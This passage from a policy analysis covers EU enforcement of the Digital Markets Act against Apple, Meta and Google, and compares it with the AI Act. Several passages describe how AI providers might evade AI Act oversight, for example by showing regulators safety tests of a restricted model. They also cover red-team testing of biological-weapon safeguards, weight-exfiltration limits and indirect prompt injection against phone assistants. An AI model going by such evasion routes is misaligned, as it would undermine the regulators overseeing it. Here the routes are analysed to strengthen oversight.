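Article 13 of the DMA forbids gatekeepers from undermining their duties by contractual, commercial or technical means, or through interface design. It also forbids them from making it unduly difficult for people to use their rights, for example by presenting choices in a non-neutral way. Apple's warning screen and its limit of one link appear to be clear examples of such conduct.

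The Commission nevertheless based its finding on Article 5(4) alone. It cited Article 13(4) only to support its explanation of why Apple could not ban purchase pages that open inside an app. It probably did not need to rely on Article 13(4) further, because a 17% commission breaches both the wording "free of charge" and its purpose. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, had backed adding those words in 2022 because a gatekeeper might otherwise allow outside sales and then charge a commission on them.

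Apple argued that to "allow" steering meant only to permit it. The Commission, relying heavily on the general duty in Article 8 to comply effectively, answered that developers must be able to steer in practice. A separate circumvention charge would therefore have added little.

There is also a legal reason for this approach. The Commission fined Apple under a power that covers breaches of Articles 5 to 7 but does not list Article 13, so a circumvention argument can support such a fine only if it establishes a breach of one of those three articles. A specification decision based on circumvention might have settled earlier what fee was acceptable.

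The Commission's order also bars Apple from any conduct with an object or effect equivalent to the conduct it prohibits. This should stop a company from keeping a forbidden fee under a new name, but only if the Commission is willing to enforce it. Apple's 15% store services commission is an obvious case for testing that willingness.

### Circumvention under the AI Act

The AI Act has no general rule like Article 13 of the DMA for providers of AI models. Four forms of circumvention seem plausible, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

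In a hypothetical case, a developer could plan a training run of 9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, just below the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold at which the AI Act presumes systemic risk, and seek further gains by letting the model compute for longer when it answers. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, so this might only delay the classification. But the AI Office would first have to learn how capable the model is, and the developer would have had no duty to notify it.

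AI developers are known from documented cases to use models in-house before releasing them, or without ever releasing them, but calling a model internal to escape the AI Act is hypothetical. The Act's duties generally depend on placing a model on the EU market, and its preamble excludes models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. It is hard to say whether this exclusion covers a model that writes most of a company's code or helps train its next public model. App developers could read the Apple terms they objected to, but few people outside an AI company would know that such a model existed.

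Some platforms already offer a different version in Europe. Apple, for example, has fees and an option to install apps from the web that are specific to the EU. Among AI developers, Meta's 2024 licence for its Llama 3.2 models that process images excluded companies and individuals based in the EU. Withholding a product is lawful and is not in itself circumvention. Hypothetically, an AI provider could give Europeans a restricted model, present the AI Office with safety tests of that model, and run a less restricted one elsewhere. Restricting the European model would do little to protect Europeans from a cyberattack launched from another continent with the less restricted one.

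A safety framework too vague to breach is the closest of the four to documented practice. Providers that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must write a framework explaining how they will assess and reduce systemic risks. Existing frameworks leave companies considerable discretion. For example, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 allowed the company to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. There may be good reasons for such a clause, and any intention to evade the AI Act is hypothetical.

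Vague commitments would still make enforcement harder. The Commission could compare Apple's 17% fee with a legal price of zero, and even then the dispute lasted for years. If a provider promises "appropriate" safeguards, officials have no such figure to use. The AI Office would do better to demand measurable commitments when it first reviews a framework, because after an incident the provider can argue that it did everything it had promised.

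## Meta's advertising choices and compliance by negotiation

The Commission's case against Meta depends on whether people choose freely when Facebook and Instagram ask to use their data for advertising. Unlike the dispute over Apple's fees, this can't be settled by a single number. Meta has shown EU users four versions of its request since November 2023. The Commission fined Meta €200 million over the first and negotiated over the rest. By early December 2026, there was no public sign that the Commission had ruled on the latest version.

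### Four versions of the same question

Meta personalises ads by combining data about what people do on Facebook and Instagram with data from other companies' websites and apps. Article 5(2) of the DMA requires consent for this. Meta must offer people who refuse a less personalised but equivalent service, and under the DMA's preamble it may not make that service worse to discourage refusal.

| Date | What users could choose | Commission's response |
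| --- | --- | --- |
| November 2023 | Consent to personalised ads, or pay a monthly subscription for no ads | Preliminary finding of a breach in July 2024, fine in April 2025 |
| November 2024 | The same choice with a cheaper subscription; people who chose ads could then ask for less personalised ones | Left open in the April 2025 decision |
| June 2025 | Minor changes | Said in July 2025 that Meta had more to do |
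| January 2026 | Ads or subscription, then a compulsory choice between personalised and less personalised ads | Welcomed before launch, no known decision since |

The fine covers March to November 2024, when users had only the first version, according to TechRadar's *Meta promises to reduce data sharing for EU users by 2026*. In its yearly compliance report, Meta (2026) argues that this version was lawful because subscribers got the same service without having their data combined, and because the EU's Court of Justice and data protection authorities have endorsed subscription models in principle. The Commission held that a choice between consenting and paying is not the specific choice the law requires.

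Meta's argument is weakest on price. Someone who links a Facebook and an Instagram account and subscribes on a phone now pays €12.99 a month, about €156 a year. Draft guidelines from the Commission and the European Data Protection Board say the alternative should not differ in its "conditions of access", which seems to rule out a fee. Meta could fairly reply that the guidelines appeared two years after it launched the subscription.

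Meta says its free option with less personalised ads uses 90% less data, according to PPC Land's *Meta's 2026 DMA report reveals WhatsApp ads, a €200M fine*. The option was easy to miss at first because users who had chosen between ads and a subscription saw a screen telling them they were "all set", and had to continue past it to find the less personalised ads. *Users still stuck in the mud* (2026), an analysis by BEUC, the umbrella group for Europe's consumer organisations, concludes that the vast majority probably never got that far. Meta removed the screen in the 2026 version.

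BEUC still considers the 2026 version unlawful. A person can buy a subscription without learning that the less personalised option exists, because that option comes second. People who choose it get ad breaks that interrupt their browsing. BEUC also believes Meta preselects personalised ads for many existing users, based on a choice they may never have seen.

Some of BEUC's objections to the wording are weaker. For example, it objects to the sentence "Your ads will be less related to your interests", which is accurate. The ad breaks are harder to defend because a company doesn't have to interrupt people just because it has less data about them. The breaks may recover some of the lost advertising income, but they also give people a reason to consent.

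The Commission has spoken cautiously about the 2026 version. A spokesperson called it "a very good step forward", according to The Current, and TechRadar reported that the Commission had approved it. But the official notice, the European Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), only "acknowledges" Meta's undertaking and says the Commission will gather evidence on its effects. In its April 2026 review, the European Commission said it would gather this evidence once Meta had fully introduced the new choice. Meta plans to send some users a final reminder in January 2027, so the Commission may not reach a verdict for some time.

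### Who proposes, who judges and what the public sees

Regulatory dialogue has few formal rules. The gatekeeper normally designs a solution and presents it to the Commission. Officials respond with their reading of the law and objections from outsiders. The company revises its proposal, and the Commission decides whether to continue the dialogue or open a case.

A gatekeeper that wants a more formal answer can submit a reasoned request about its planned measures, with a public version for others to comment on. The Commission may decline to act on the request. No gatekeeper had asked for a specification decision by the time of the 2026 review, although several had complained that the rules were unclear. Gatekeepers may prefer some ambiguity to a binding instruction. Meta had less to gain from asking, because specification decisions cover Article 5 duties only where the Commission suspects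 circumvention.

Little of this negotiation is public. Outsiders learn the results from compliance reports, annual workshops and company announcements, and the Commission complains that gatekeepers often do not say that the DMA was the reason for a change. Meta did say so, but its account differs from the Commission's. The Commission describes "close dialogue" followed by an undertaking. Meta writes that it engaged "to avoid significant fines" and that the Commission "compelled" it to change how it presents the less personalised option. Without minutes or drafts, outsiders cannot tell what each side asked for or gave up.

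The dates give some idea of why Meta changed its advertising choices. It made its largest change, introducing less personalised ads, a little over four months after the Commission's preliminary findings, when it faced a possible fine but before the decision. The April 2025 decision added an order to comply, with the threat of daily penalties. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $164.5 billion, the maximum would have been roughly $22.5 million a day, enough to exceed the original fine within 11 days. Meta made its minor changes in June 2025. After the Commission announced in July that these fell short, as PYMNTS's *Meta Agrees to Give EU Users More Personalized Ad Choice* recounts, Meta agreed to the compulsory second choice.

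The Commission does not appear to have imposed any daily penalties, and in March 2026 BEUC urged it to start. Meta has challenged the decision in court.

Meta's undertaking on ads is also not a binding commitment of the kind other EU laws provide for. On 30 November 2026, the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding under the Digital Services Act and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*. One promise is to let users reach the tool for reporting illegal content within two clicks, down from between 11 and 20. Anyone with a phone could show that Meta had missed that target. If Meta departs from its undertaking on ads, however, the Commission would have to show that the new screens breach the DMA or the April 2025 order.

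### Why there is no target for refusals

The Commission tracks how many people accept consent screens, refuse them or put off the decision. The refusal rate is above 45% at some gatekeepers and reaches 90% in some situations. The review does not name the companies.

These figures show that many people will refuse if refusing is easy enough. They do not show what share should refuse, and the Commission says that Article 5(2) sets no target. The law leaves the choice to each person. If there were a target of, say, 50%, a company could comply by using a slanted screen to nudge people towards refusal, and their choice would be no freer than if it had nudged them towards consent. The right share would also vary with the service. Someone may be happy for a video app to know their tastes but not for a dating service to use their Facebook profile.

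Refusal rates are more useful for comparing two versions of a screen. Suppose a company shows half of a random sample of users one version and the other half a version with the options in a different order. If 20% refuse in one group and 50% in the other, the design is strongly influencing their decisions. The Commission intends to use behavioural evidence when it assesses consent screens. BEUC says Meta has provided no proof that it tested its 2026 screens for neutrality. Meta calls the choice neutral and compares the second screen to a dimmer switch, but these descriptions are not evidence of how users react to the screens.

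### Apple's browser choice, closed without a fine

Article 6(3) requires Apple to let iPhone users remove apps and change default settings easily, and to offer them a choice of web browsers. The Commission opened a case in March 2024 because it suspected that the poor design of Apple's first choice screen kept people from choosing freely. During talks with the Commission, Apple removed some of the obstacles, let users delete more apps and put the default settings in one menu. The Commission closed the case in April 2025, on the same day it fined Apple over App Store payments.

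BEUC called these changes a significant improvement, so its criticism of Meta is not an objection to negotiated solutions in general. The Commission also points to growth at smaller browsers. Aloha reported a 250% increase in new users, and Firefox said its daily iPhone users had doubled in Germany and France.

Those figures are weaker evidence for the negotiated changes than they look. Aloha's figure dates from April 2024, a few weeks after the first choice screen appeared and long before the case closed, so it reflects the design the Commission was objecting to. Firefox's figure dates from March 2025 and may partly reflect the later changes. Both figures come from companies that benefit from the rule.

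Meta also changed its product during the investigation, yet it paid a fine for the months before the change. A plausible explanation is that Apple's changes met the Commission's concerns and Meta's had not yet done so. But the Commission has published no general rule on when a company that fixes a breach must still pay a fine for the period before the fix. If fixing a breach always cancelled the fine, companies could safely put off complying until the Commission objected, but they would have less reason to settle if a fix never cancelled it.

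### The case for negotiating, and its costs

The theory behind this approach is responsive regulation, which Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite set out in 1992. A regulator starts with persuasion, becomes harsher if the company resists and eases off when it cooperates. *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act* (Tzanaki and Nowag, 2026) applies the theory to the DMA and distinguishes self-compliance, cooperative compliance and enforced compliance. On this view, negotiation works because the Commission can escalate, so a regulator with strong powers should seldom need to use them.

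Negotiation has practical advantages too. It can be quicker than litigation and costs the public less, because the company does most of the design work. It also draws on what the company's engineers know. Apple and Alphabet, for instance, have been building a tool for moving messages, photos and passwords between iPhones and Android phones, and released a test version in December 2025. Commission officials could hardly have designed it themselves, and they credit the talks with much of the progress on moving data between services.

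Tzanaki and Nowag also expect repeated dealings to discourage tactical behaviour, since a company that misleads officials will have to deal with them again. Meta's case only partly supports this. The company kept returning with better offers, but it took 26 months to get from the first version to the fourth.

Delaying compliance can be profitable. Spread over the roughly eight months it covers, the €200 million fine comes to about €0.8 million a day, or around 0.2% of Meta's average daily revenue worldwide. If the first version earned Meta more than that a day in extra EU advertising income, keeping it was profitable even after the fine. It is not publicly known whether it did. Daily penalties near the maximum would make delay unprofitable, but they would deter companies only if companies expect the Commission to impose them.

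Tzanaki and Nowag, who broadly favour the DMA's design, accept that it gives the Commission almost absolute discretion over which problems to pursue and how. Courts have little to review while the Commission and a company are still negotiating. Officials may also rely too heavily on advice from the company's rivals. Respondents to the 2026 review called the process opaque, and many wanted firmer and faster action against companies that comply only formally. The Commission replied that it would publicise the results of successful talks more widely, which would help outsiders judge the results but not the negotiations that produced them.

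Meta's users gained a free option with less tracking, possibly years before a court could have ordered one. The more serious problem is that the Commission welcomed the 2026 version before anyone could know how users would respond to it.

### What to measure before accepting a fix

To assess Meta's advertising choice screens, the Commission would need results from randomised tests of the order, wording and default setting, and a check that people understand what they have agreed to. It would also need to know how many more interruptions people get if they refuse. Meta can run such tests cheaply on a small share of its users. Officials should see the test plan in advance so that Meta cannot run twenty tests and submit only the best result. Both sides should also agree which results would reopen the talks.

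A safety duty for an AI model needs a different measurement. Suppose a provider offers to strengthen its safeguards against people seeking help with biological weapons. The AI Office could have skilled testers attack the model before and after the change, with the same time and tools, and record how often they succeed and how long they take. It would have to keep some tests secret, so that the provider couldn't train the model to pass them, and repeat the testing on each major new version.

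Meta complains that another DMA duty, the ban on exploiting business users' data, requires it to "demonstrate a negative". An AI provider would face the same difficulty in showing that its safeguards can't be bypassed, even if every test attack failed. If 300 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the 95% confidence level. Real attackers also learn from one another, so their attempts are not independent. The number of hours a capable team needs to find a reliable way past the safeguards may therefore be more informative than the success rate.

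Before accepting a provider's offer, the AI Office would also have to decide how much resistance to attack a safeguard needs and write the figure down, because a safeguard that a determined amateur can defeat in an afternoon has failed. The Commission rightly sets no comparable threshold for refusals on consent screens, since any share of refusals can result from a free choice.

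## Technical instructions written for Apple and Google

The Commission has written exact requirements for individual companies before, though not for AI safety. It adopted two specification decisions for Apple in March 2025 and two for Google in July 2026. The Apple decisions cover connected devices, such as smartwatches and headphones, and how Apple handles developers' requests for access to iPhone features. The Google decisions cover rival AI assistants on Android phones and the sharing of search data, including with chatbots that search the web.

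### A decision in six months

Three of the four cases show how the six-month procedure works in practice.

| Step | Apple: connected devices | Google: search data | Google: AI assistants on Android |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case opens | 19 September 2024 | 27 January 2026 | 27 January 2026 |
| Preliminary findings and draft measures | 18 December 2024 | 16 April 2026 | 27 April 2026 |
| Binding decision | 19 March 2025 | 16 July 2026 | 16 July 2026 |
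| Last fixed deadline for the company | 1 June 2027 | January 2027 | 1 August 2028 |

In the case on Apple's devices, the Commission published its draft measures on the day it sent them to Apple, so that outsiders could comment on whether the measures would work. It received 63 responses and passed them all to Apple, according to the European Commission's *Summary of Commission Decision of 19 March 2025* (2025). Apple replied to the findings in January. A committee of national representatives backed the measures on 18 March, and the Commission adopted them the next day.

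The Commission has met the six-month deadline for writing the instructions in all four cases, which is quick compared with the 13 months it needed for the App Store payment decision. That deadline does not cover carrying out the instructions. Both companies have been subject to the underlying duties since March 2024, but Apple's last fixed deadline falls more than three years after that date, and Google's more than four.

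### Apple and the saved Wi-Fi passwords

One of the iPhone features Apple must share under Article 6(7), the interoperability duty, concerns Wi-Fi. An Apple Watch receives the networks and passwords saved on its owner's iPhone and joins those networks automatically, while owners of other watches had to add each network by hand. The law does not mention Wi-Fi or list the details Apple must share.

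The draft measures, in the European Commission's *For public consultation in case DMA.100203* (2024), listed them one by one, down to the identifier of each access point. They also barred Apple from showing permission prompts that its own devices do not need. The final decision set two dates, according to the European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings*:

- By the end of 2025, Apple had to share each network's name, its password, its security settings and whether it broadcasts its name.
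- By 1 June 2026, Apple had to share any other Wi-Fi information that it gives its own devices.

An engineer can build from this list, and a rival can quickly check whether its watch receives the password.

The Commission could be so exact because it had Apple's own products as a benchmark. It could require Apple to treat other smartwatches the same as its own, without working out how well a smartwatch ought to connect to an iPhone. It applied the same standard to all nine features in the decision. Other companies must get new functions as soon as Apple's own products do, and their customers must not face more cumbersome settings than Apple's.

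The second Apple decision sets out a procedure for handling developers' requests. Apple has 20 working days to decide whether a request is eligible and 40 to present a project plan. Development may take 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity, and the whole process may take no more than 24 months. A developer whose request is rejected can appeal to an internal board and then go to an independent conciliator, whom Apple pays if the developer is a small or medium-sized business.

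MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025) reported that Apple called the new rules bad for its products and users, while the European Commission said it was "providing regulatory certainty". Apple has challenged both decisions in court but has built much of what they require. By December 2025 it had opened at least four features: pairing a device by holding it near the phone, notifications, fast direct Wi-Fi connections, and the short-range radio used for payments and smart cards. The Commission listed automatic Wi-Fi connection among the features due during 2026. That listing may refer only to the second stage, or Apple may have missed the first deadline.

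Apple also reported solutions for 22 developer requests. By March 2026, Alphabet had received 57 public requests and had released no solutions in response. The comparison is rough because the requests differ in difficulty, but only Apple had binding time limits then. At Microsoft's request, Apple will let iPhone users in the EU paste copied text on a Windows PC from autumn 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Apple Yields to EU Pressure To Bring iPhone-To-Windows Clipboard Sync to Europe*.

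### Google and the meaning of "anonymised"

Article 6(11) requires Google to offer other search engines anonymised data on what people search for, see and click on, on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. Google's first version left out 90% to 100% of unique search queries and excluded AI chatbots, and hardly anyone used it. After two years of talks, the Commission concluded that a specification was the fastest way forward, according to the search-data page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*.

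The difficult word was "anonymised". Google must now take three main steps before it shares a record:

1. It removes usernames, internet addresses and exact times, so that nobody can readily link two searches to the same person.
2. It drops unusually long queries and those with rare terms, such as full names or account numbers.
3. It makes the remaining details less precise, or drops the query, until each user belongs to a group of at least 1,000 people with the same location, device type and language.

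If only 400 people in a small town searched in Estonian on a certain type of device, Google would have to replace the town with a larger area or leave their searches out.

Google had to publish information on how to apply for the data by the end of August 2026, provide sample data by September and finish the dataset by November. It must set a price by January 2027, when sharing begins. An established search service needs at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU to qualify, and every recipient must pass an independent audit before receiving any data. An AI developer that qualifies may use the data to improve its chatbot's search function, but not to train a general-purpose model.

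Google warned that the July measures could weaken privacy and security, according to BTW Media. It has appealed against both decisions and asked for interim relief. In *The Price Of Being A Gatekeeper* (2026), the London law firm Macfarlanes expects Google to argue that search queries often contain sensitive personal information and that the law does not entitle chatbots to the data. The firm also notes that Google could not get the data back if it later won.

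The privacy objection has some merit, even though Google benefits commercially from sharing as little as possible. The minimum of 1,000 applies to location, device and language, but the words of a query can also reveal who typed it. A filter for rare terms will probably miss some of these queries, so the Commission also relies on yearly audits and on contracts that ban attempts to identify people. It will review the measures every two years and can reopen the case if tests show that the anonymisation does not work.

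### AI assistants on Android

The second Google decision covers 11 Android features. The Android page of the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* sorts them into four groups: ways to call up an assistant, information about what the user is doing, actions in other apps, and the phone's computing resources. Google's assistant Gemini already has this access. Google must open nearly all of these features to rivals by 1 August 2027, but it has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once.

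An assistant that can read the screen, open apps and send messages could do a lot of damage. Apple is not bound by this decision, but it has the same duty under Article 6(7) and objected strongly to the April draft. In its response to the consultation, Apple (2026) argued that attackers could trick an assistant with instructions hidden in the content it reads (indirect prompt injection). It also argued that users cannot judge so many consent requests and that the draft gave Google no way to exclude a malicious developer. It accused the Commission of redesigning an operating system based on less than three months' work.

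The final decision partly addresses these objections. For five sensitive features, including control of other apps, Google may require rival assistants to meet privacy and security criteria. Google and independent bodies will certify the assistants. Google must publish draft criteria by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, and applicants must get an answer within four weeks.

Alba Ribera Martínez criticises this arrangement in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026). One permitted criterion is that an assistant be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of AI acting on a user's behalf. The decision sets no test for this, so Google will help decide what it means for its own competitors. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant on consistent evidence of serious and immediate harm, but the decision does not specify how strong that evidence must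 be.

In the Apple case, the Commission refused to let a gatekeeper choose who gets access, partly because outsiders cannot verify a judgement about trust. Ribera Martínez thinks the Commission later changed course probably because it considers AI assistants riskier than headphones and watches. That would be a good reason for stricter checks, but the Commission did not write those checks itself. It could list the Wi-Fi details a watch needs, whereas for the security of an AI assistant it relied on the word "adequately".

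### Who delayed Siri AI?

In June 2026 Apple announced that Siri AI, its rebuilt assistant, would not come to iPhones and iPads in the EU with that year's software update. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* blames the DMA and says regulators accepted none of the company's proposals. It was the second European delay for Apple's AI features, and this time Apple gave no release date, as Stan (2026) noted in *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*.

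Apple says the DMA would force it to give any AI system nearly unlimited access to a user's device. It proposed launching Siri AI in the EU while phasing in a "Trusted System Agent" over 18 months. This software would sit between rival assistants and the phone. The Commission replied that nothing in the DMA stops Apple from launching new products, and that Apple had not developed compliant solutions. InfoCom's *Νέα αντιπαράθεση Apple και ΕΕ για το Siri AI και τον DMA* (2026) gives both accounts.

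The DMA does not ban Siri AI, but if Apple gives its own assistant new access to the iPhone, it must give rival assistants equally effective access. Apple's plan would have given Siri AI a head start of up to 18 months over them.

Apple did release Siri AI in the EU for Mac computers and its Vision Pro headset, whose operating systems the DMA does not cover. This supports Apple's claim that the law caused the delay, but it does not show that security was the obstacle. PhoneArena's *Apple says Siri AI will be delayed in the European Union* (2026) suggests that Apple may be more worried about users abandoning Siri for rivals.

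Five weeks after Apple's announcement, the Commission gave Google just over a year to open similar features on Android, during which Gemini would keep its access. Apple could fairly ask why its own 18-month plan was unacceptable. One difference is that Gemini already had these features, while Apple wanted to launch new ones before sharing them. It is also unclear whether the Trusted System Agent would have given rivals the same access as Siri or slower, narrower access.

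Either Apple or the Commission could have started a specification case to settle these questions. The Commission has opened all four cases so far on its own initiative, even though gatekeepers complain that the rules are unclear. If Apple had requested a specification, the public could have commented on its proposal, and the Commission would have given a binding answer.

### Specification and the Code of Practice

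The AI Act's duty to reduce systemic risk is at least as vague as the DMA's duty to provide effective interoperability. The Commission can make the AI Act's duty concrete mainly through the Code of Practice and requests for measures under Article 93.

| | DMA specification decision | Code of Practice | Request for measures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | The Commission | Independent experts; each signatory to the safety chapter then writes its own framework | The Commission |
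| Who follows it | One gatekeeper | Providers that sign | One provider |
| When | Within six months of opening a case, without a finding of breach | Published in July 2025 | No fixed period; for systemic risks, only after an evaluation raises serious concern |
| If a company ignores it | Fine of up to 10% of turnover, daily penalties | It must show compliance in another way | Fine of up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

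The Code applies to many providers at once and could be written without waiting for a dispute, but it leaves much of the detail to the companies. A provider's safety framework is more like the solution a gatekeeper proposes at the start of regulatory dialogue than like the Commission's list of Wi-Fi details.

A request for measures could be as exact as a specification decision. For systemic risks, however, it comes late because it must follow an evaluation. The AI Act also does not require the Commission to publish a draft for outside comment. Publishing the drafts for Apple and Google brought in engineers from other companies and led to changes in the measures. Publishing a full draft on model security would be unwise, since a detailed list of defences would help thieves, but the AI Office could show it to vetted specialists.

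### How exact a safety instruction could be

Model security is probably the easiest area to write exact instructions for. The AI Office could, for example, tell a provider to encrypt its model's weights, require two people to approve any copy, and cap how much data can leave the servers holding the weights each day. If the weights take up 1 terabyte and the cap is 10 gigabytes a day, copying them out under the cap would take 100 days, which gives the company time to notice. Inspectors could check each measure, but they could not be sure that the measures would stop a well-funded intelligence agency, which might bribe an employee or find a route the cap does not cover.

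Risk assessment is harder because it has no equivalent of the Apple Watch, which already gets the right treatment and can serve as the standard. For some risks, researchers could create a substitute by giving one group of novices the model and another only a search engine, then comparing how far each gets with a harmless task that resembles a step in making a biological weapon. This would show how much the model helps. How much help is acceptable would still be a political judgement, and results on the harmless task may not predict results on the dangerous one well.

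The AI Office could be more exact about procedure, as the Commission was with Apple's handling of requests. It could specify which risks a provider must test for, how many hours outside experts get with the model, whether they can test it without its safeguards, and how long before release the results are due. A provider could follow all of this and still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for, but the AI Office would know what the provider had done.

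An exact instruction can also be wrong. If the AI Office lists poor safety tests, companies will still work towards them and may put less effort into better ones. The Commission faced similar uncertainty in the search-data decision, so it set a minimum group size of 1,000 and kept the power to change it. Reviews every two years may be enough for search data, but the AI Office would have to review its safety tests with every major new model.

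## The Google fines of July 2026 and the American trade response

The Commission fined Google €890 million in two older DMA cases one week after giving it those instructions on Android and search data. It had opened both cases on 25 March 2024, the same day as its cases against Apple and Meta, but took almost 28 months to decide them, compared with 13 for the other two. By then the US government had made the EU's technology rules part of its trade talks with Brussels. President Donald Trump promised an investigation and new tariffs a day after the fines.

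### From the opening to the fines

The first case concerns self-preferencing, which Article 6(5) forbids. Someone who searches for hotels in Brussels may see Google's own hotel results at the top of the page, with pictures and filters, while a rival comparison site gets an ordinary link further down. The second case concerns Google Play, the company's Android app store, and the same steering duty that Apple breached.

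On 19 March 2025, just before the 12-month target date, the Commission sent Google its preliminary view that the company was breaking both rules. In the Play case, it objected to technical limits on steering and to excessive fees, according to European Interest's *Commission sends preliminary findings to Alphabet under the Digital Markets Act*.

The final decisions took another 16 months. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, called the cases complicated. Kirkwood (2026), in *The High Stakes Behind the EU’s €890M Google DMA Fine*, mentions reports that officials wanted to give Google more time to offer solutions, and other reports that they feared Trump's reaction. Eighteen organisations wrote to demand a decision on search, and more than 60 later signed an open letter asking Commission President Ursula von der Leyen for firmer enforcement.

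On 23 July 2026, the European Commission fined Google €460 million over search and €430 million over Google Play. According to *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google displayed its own shopping, hotel, transport and sports results more prominently than similar services from others. It also stopped app developers from freely promoting outside offers. As with Apple, the Commission accepted that Google may charge for introducing a new customer to a developer, but found that Google charged too much and for too long.

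These were Google's first fines under the DMA; Apple and Meta had received theirs in April 2025. Google's fines totaled about $1 billion, or roughly 0.25% of Alphabet's 2025 revenue of just over $400 billion, far below the legal maximum. The search fine was less than a fifth of the €2.42 billion Google had to pay in the 2017 shopping case, although that case covered many more years of conduct.

### What Google changed

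The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, which ran out around 21 September. After that, it could impose periodic penalty payments of up to about $55 million a day on the 2025 figures. Google had already made or offered most of the known changes before the decisions:

- **Free search results:** Google had started testing a new presentation of its shopping, hotel and flight services. The Commission called this substantial progress.
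- **Flights and hotels:** Google had removed its flights unit from the results page. A user who clicks on a hotel now gets a preview of the search results for that hotel.
- **Shopping ads and sports results:** Google was testing changes that the Commission had yet to assess.
- **AI search:** Google had proposed how to apply the decision to AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above the results, and to AI Mode, its conversational search. Talks on this were to continue.
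- **Google Play:** New worldwide terms from 30 June 2026 let developers steer customers elsewhere, for a fee.

These changes show what Google was willing to offer when it expected a fine, but not whether it had complied by the September deadline.

The Play terms raise the same question as Apple's. According to Kirkwood, Google charges 10% on recurring subscriptions that customers buy after following a link, and 15% on such sales in one of its programmes for games. The 10% fee apparently continues for as long as the customer keeps paying. The Commission had just fined Google partly for charging over too long a period, yet it called the new terms "good progress towards compliance".

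The search changes are harder to judge because a fair results page has no single correct layout. Google says it has not substantially changed how it ranks results. The Initiative for Neutral Search, which campaigns on the issue, warned that Google could regain its advantage if the ban on self-preferencing did not cover AI Overviews and AI Mode. If an AI summary at the top of the page answers their question, users may have little reason to scroll down to the redesigned results.

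Google said it was considering an appeal. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, argued that the ruling would make products worse and harm European businesses and consumers.

### The American response

The fines interrupted a new round of diplomacy. In April 2026 the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing the DMA with the Commission "really for the first time ever", as quoted in *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026) by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. A Commission delegation travelled to Washington in early July to discuss how such a dialogue might work.

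US Trade Representative Greer responded on the day of the fines. In USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026), he called the decisions part of an increasingly aggressive approach to American technology companies and added that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire".

Trump went further on 24 July. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* (2026) reports that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers and announced an investigation under Section 301, the part of US trade law that allows tariffs against unfair foreign practices. Mason's *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* reports that he also promised the penalties would be "entirely reversed", but only the Commission or the EU courts can reverse a Commission decision.

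The Trade Representative has to start a Section 301 investigation, so a post by the president does not open one. The Trade Representative also has to ask the foreign government for consultations, give notice and invite comments. The office did all this in June for a case on German drug prices and also scheduled a hearing (USTR, 2026).

There is no clear sign that USTR has opened a Section 301 case over the EU's digital rules. In early August, it had not formally done so but expected to soon, according to Insider.gr's *Η νέα στρατηγική των Βρυξελλών απέναντι στις απειλές για δασμούς*, which summarises reporting by Politico. That month, the law firm Covington's *Current and Forthcoming Section 301 Trade Actions by the Trump Administration* (2026) listed the case only among those that USTR might start.

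There is less evidence for the autumn. Reed Smith's *Trump 2.0 tariff tracker*, updated on 3 November, lists no digital case in its EU entry. But its Germany entry also leaves out the drug-price case, so an omission does not prove much. The investigation had probably not begun by early December, though it may have opened quietly in the last few weeks.

USTR could have moved much faster. Its case on goods made with forced labour took 134 days from opening to tariffs. At that pace, a digital case opened on the day of Trump's post would have produced tariffs by 5 December. Mason points out that Trump could also revive a dormant investigation from his first term into European digital services taxes.

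Meanwhile, the US has imposed or proposed other tariffs on EU goods, and their timing makes them easy to mistake for retaliation.

| Subject of the US case | Opened | Tariff on EU goods | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failure to ban imports made with forced labour | 12 March 2026 | 10% | In force since 24 July |
| Excess manufacturing capacity | 11 March 2026 | Up to 15%, or 20% as an alternative | Proposed on 25 November; hearings start on 25 January 2027 |
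| EU fines on US technology companies | Announced by Trump on 24 July 2026; no known formal opening | None proposed | Apparently not started |

USTR announced the forced-labour tariffs on the same day as the Google fines, but it had been working on them since March and applied them to 60 economies. It also opened the overcapacity case four months before the fines (USTR, 2026). In November it issued findings in that case against 14 economies, concerning state support that lets factories produce more than market demand would justify (USTR, 2026). Both cases help the administration rebuild tariffs that the Supreme Court struck down in February.

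The proposed 15% also matches the ceiling in the Turnberry agreement, the July 2025 trade deal between the EU and the US. A Commission spokesperson rejected the finding but said he expected the US to respect that ceiling, according to Frankl's *EU weist US-Vorwürfe wegen Überkapazitäten zurück* (2026). The alternative rate of 20% could apply if the US finds consultations or existing commitments unsatisfactory, according to the National Law Review's *Tariff-ied!* (2026). That possibility gives the US some extra bargaining power, but the case concerns factory overcapacity and is not a penalty for the Google fines.

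The US government has also taken its objections to court. In September 2026 the Justice Department applied to support X, Elon Musk's social network, in its challenge to a €120 million fine under the Digital Services Act. Boston 25 News' *EU vows to defend its stand against X* quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying the case would not change relations with Washington.

### Did trade pressure weaken enforcement?

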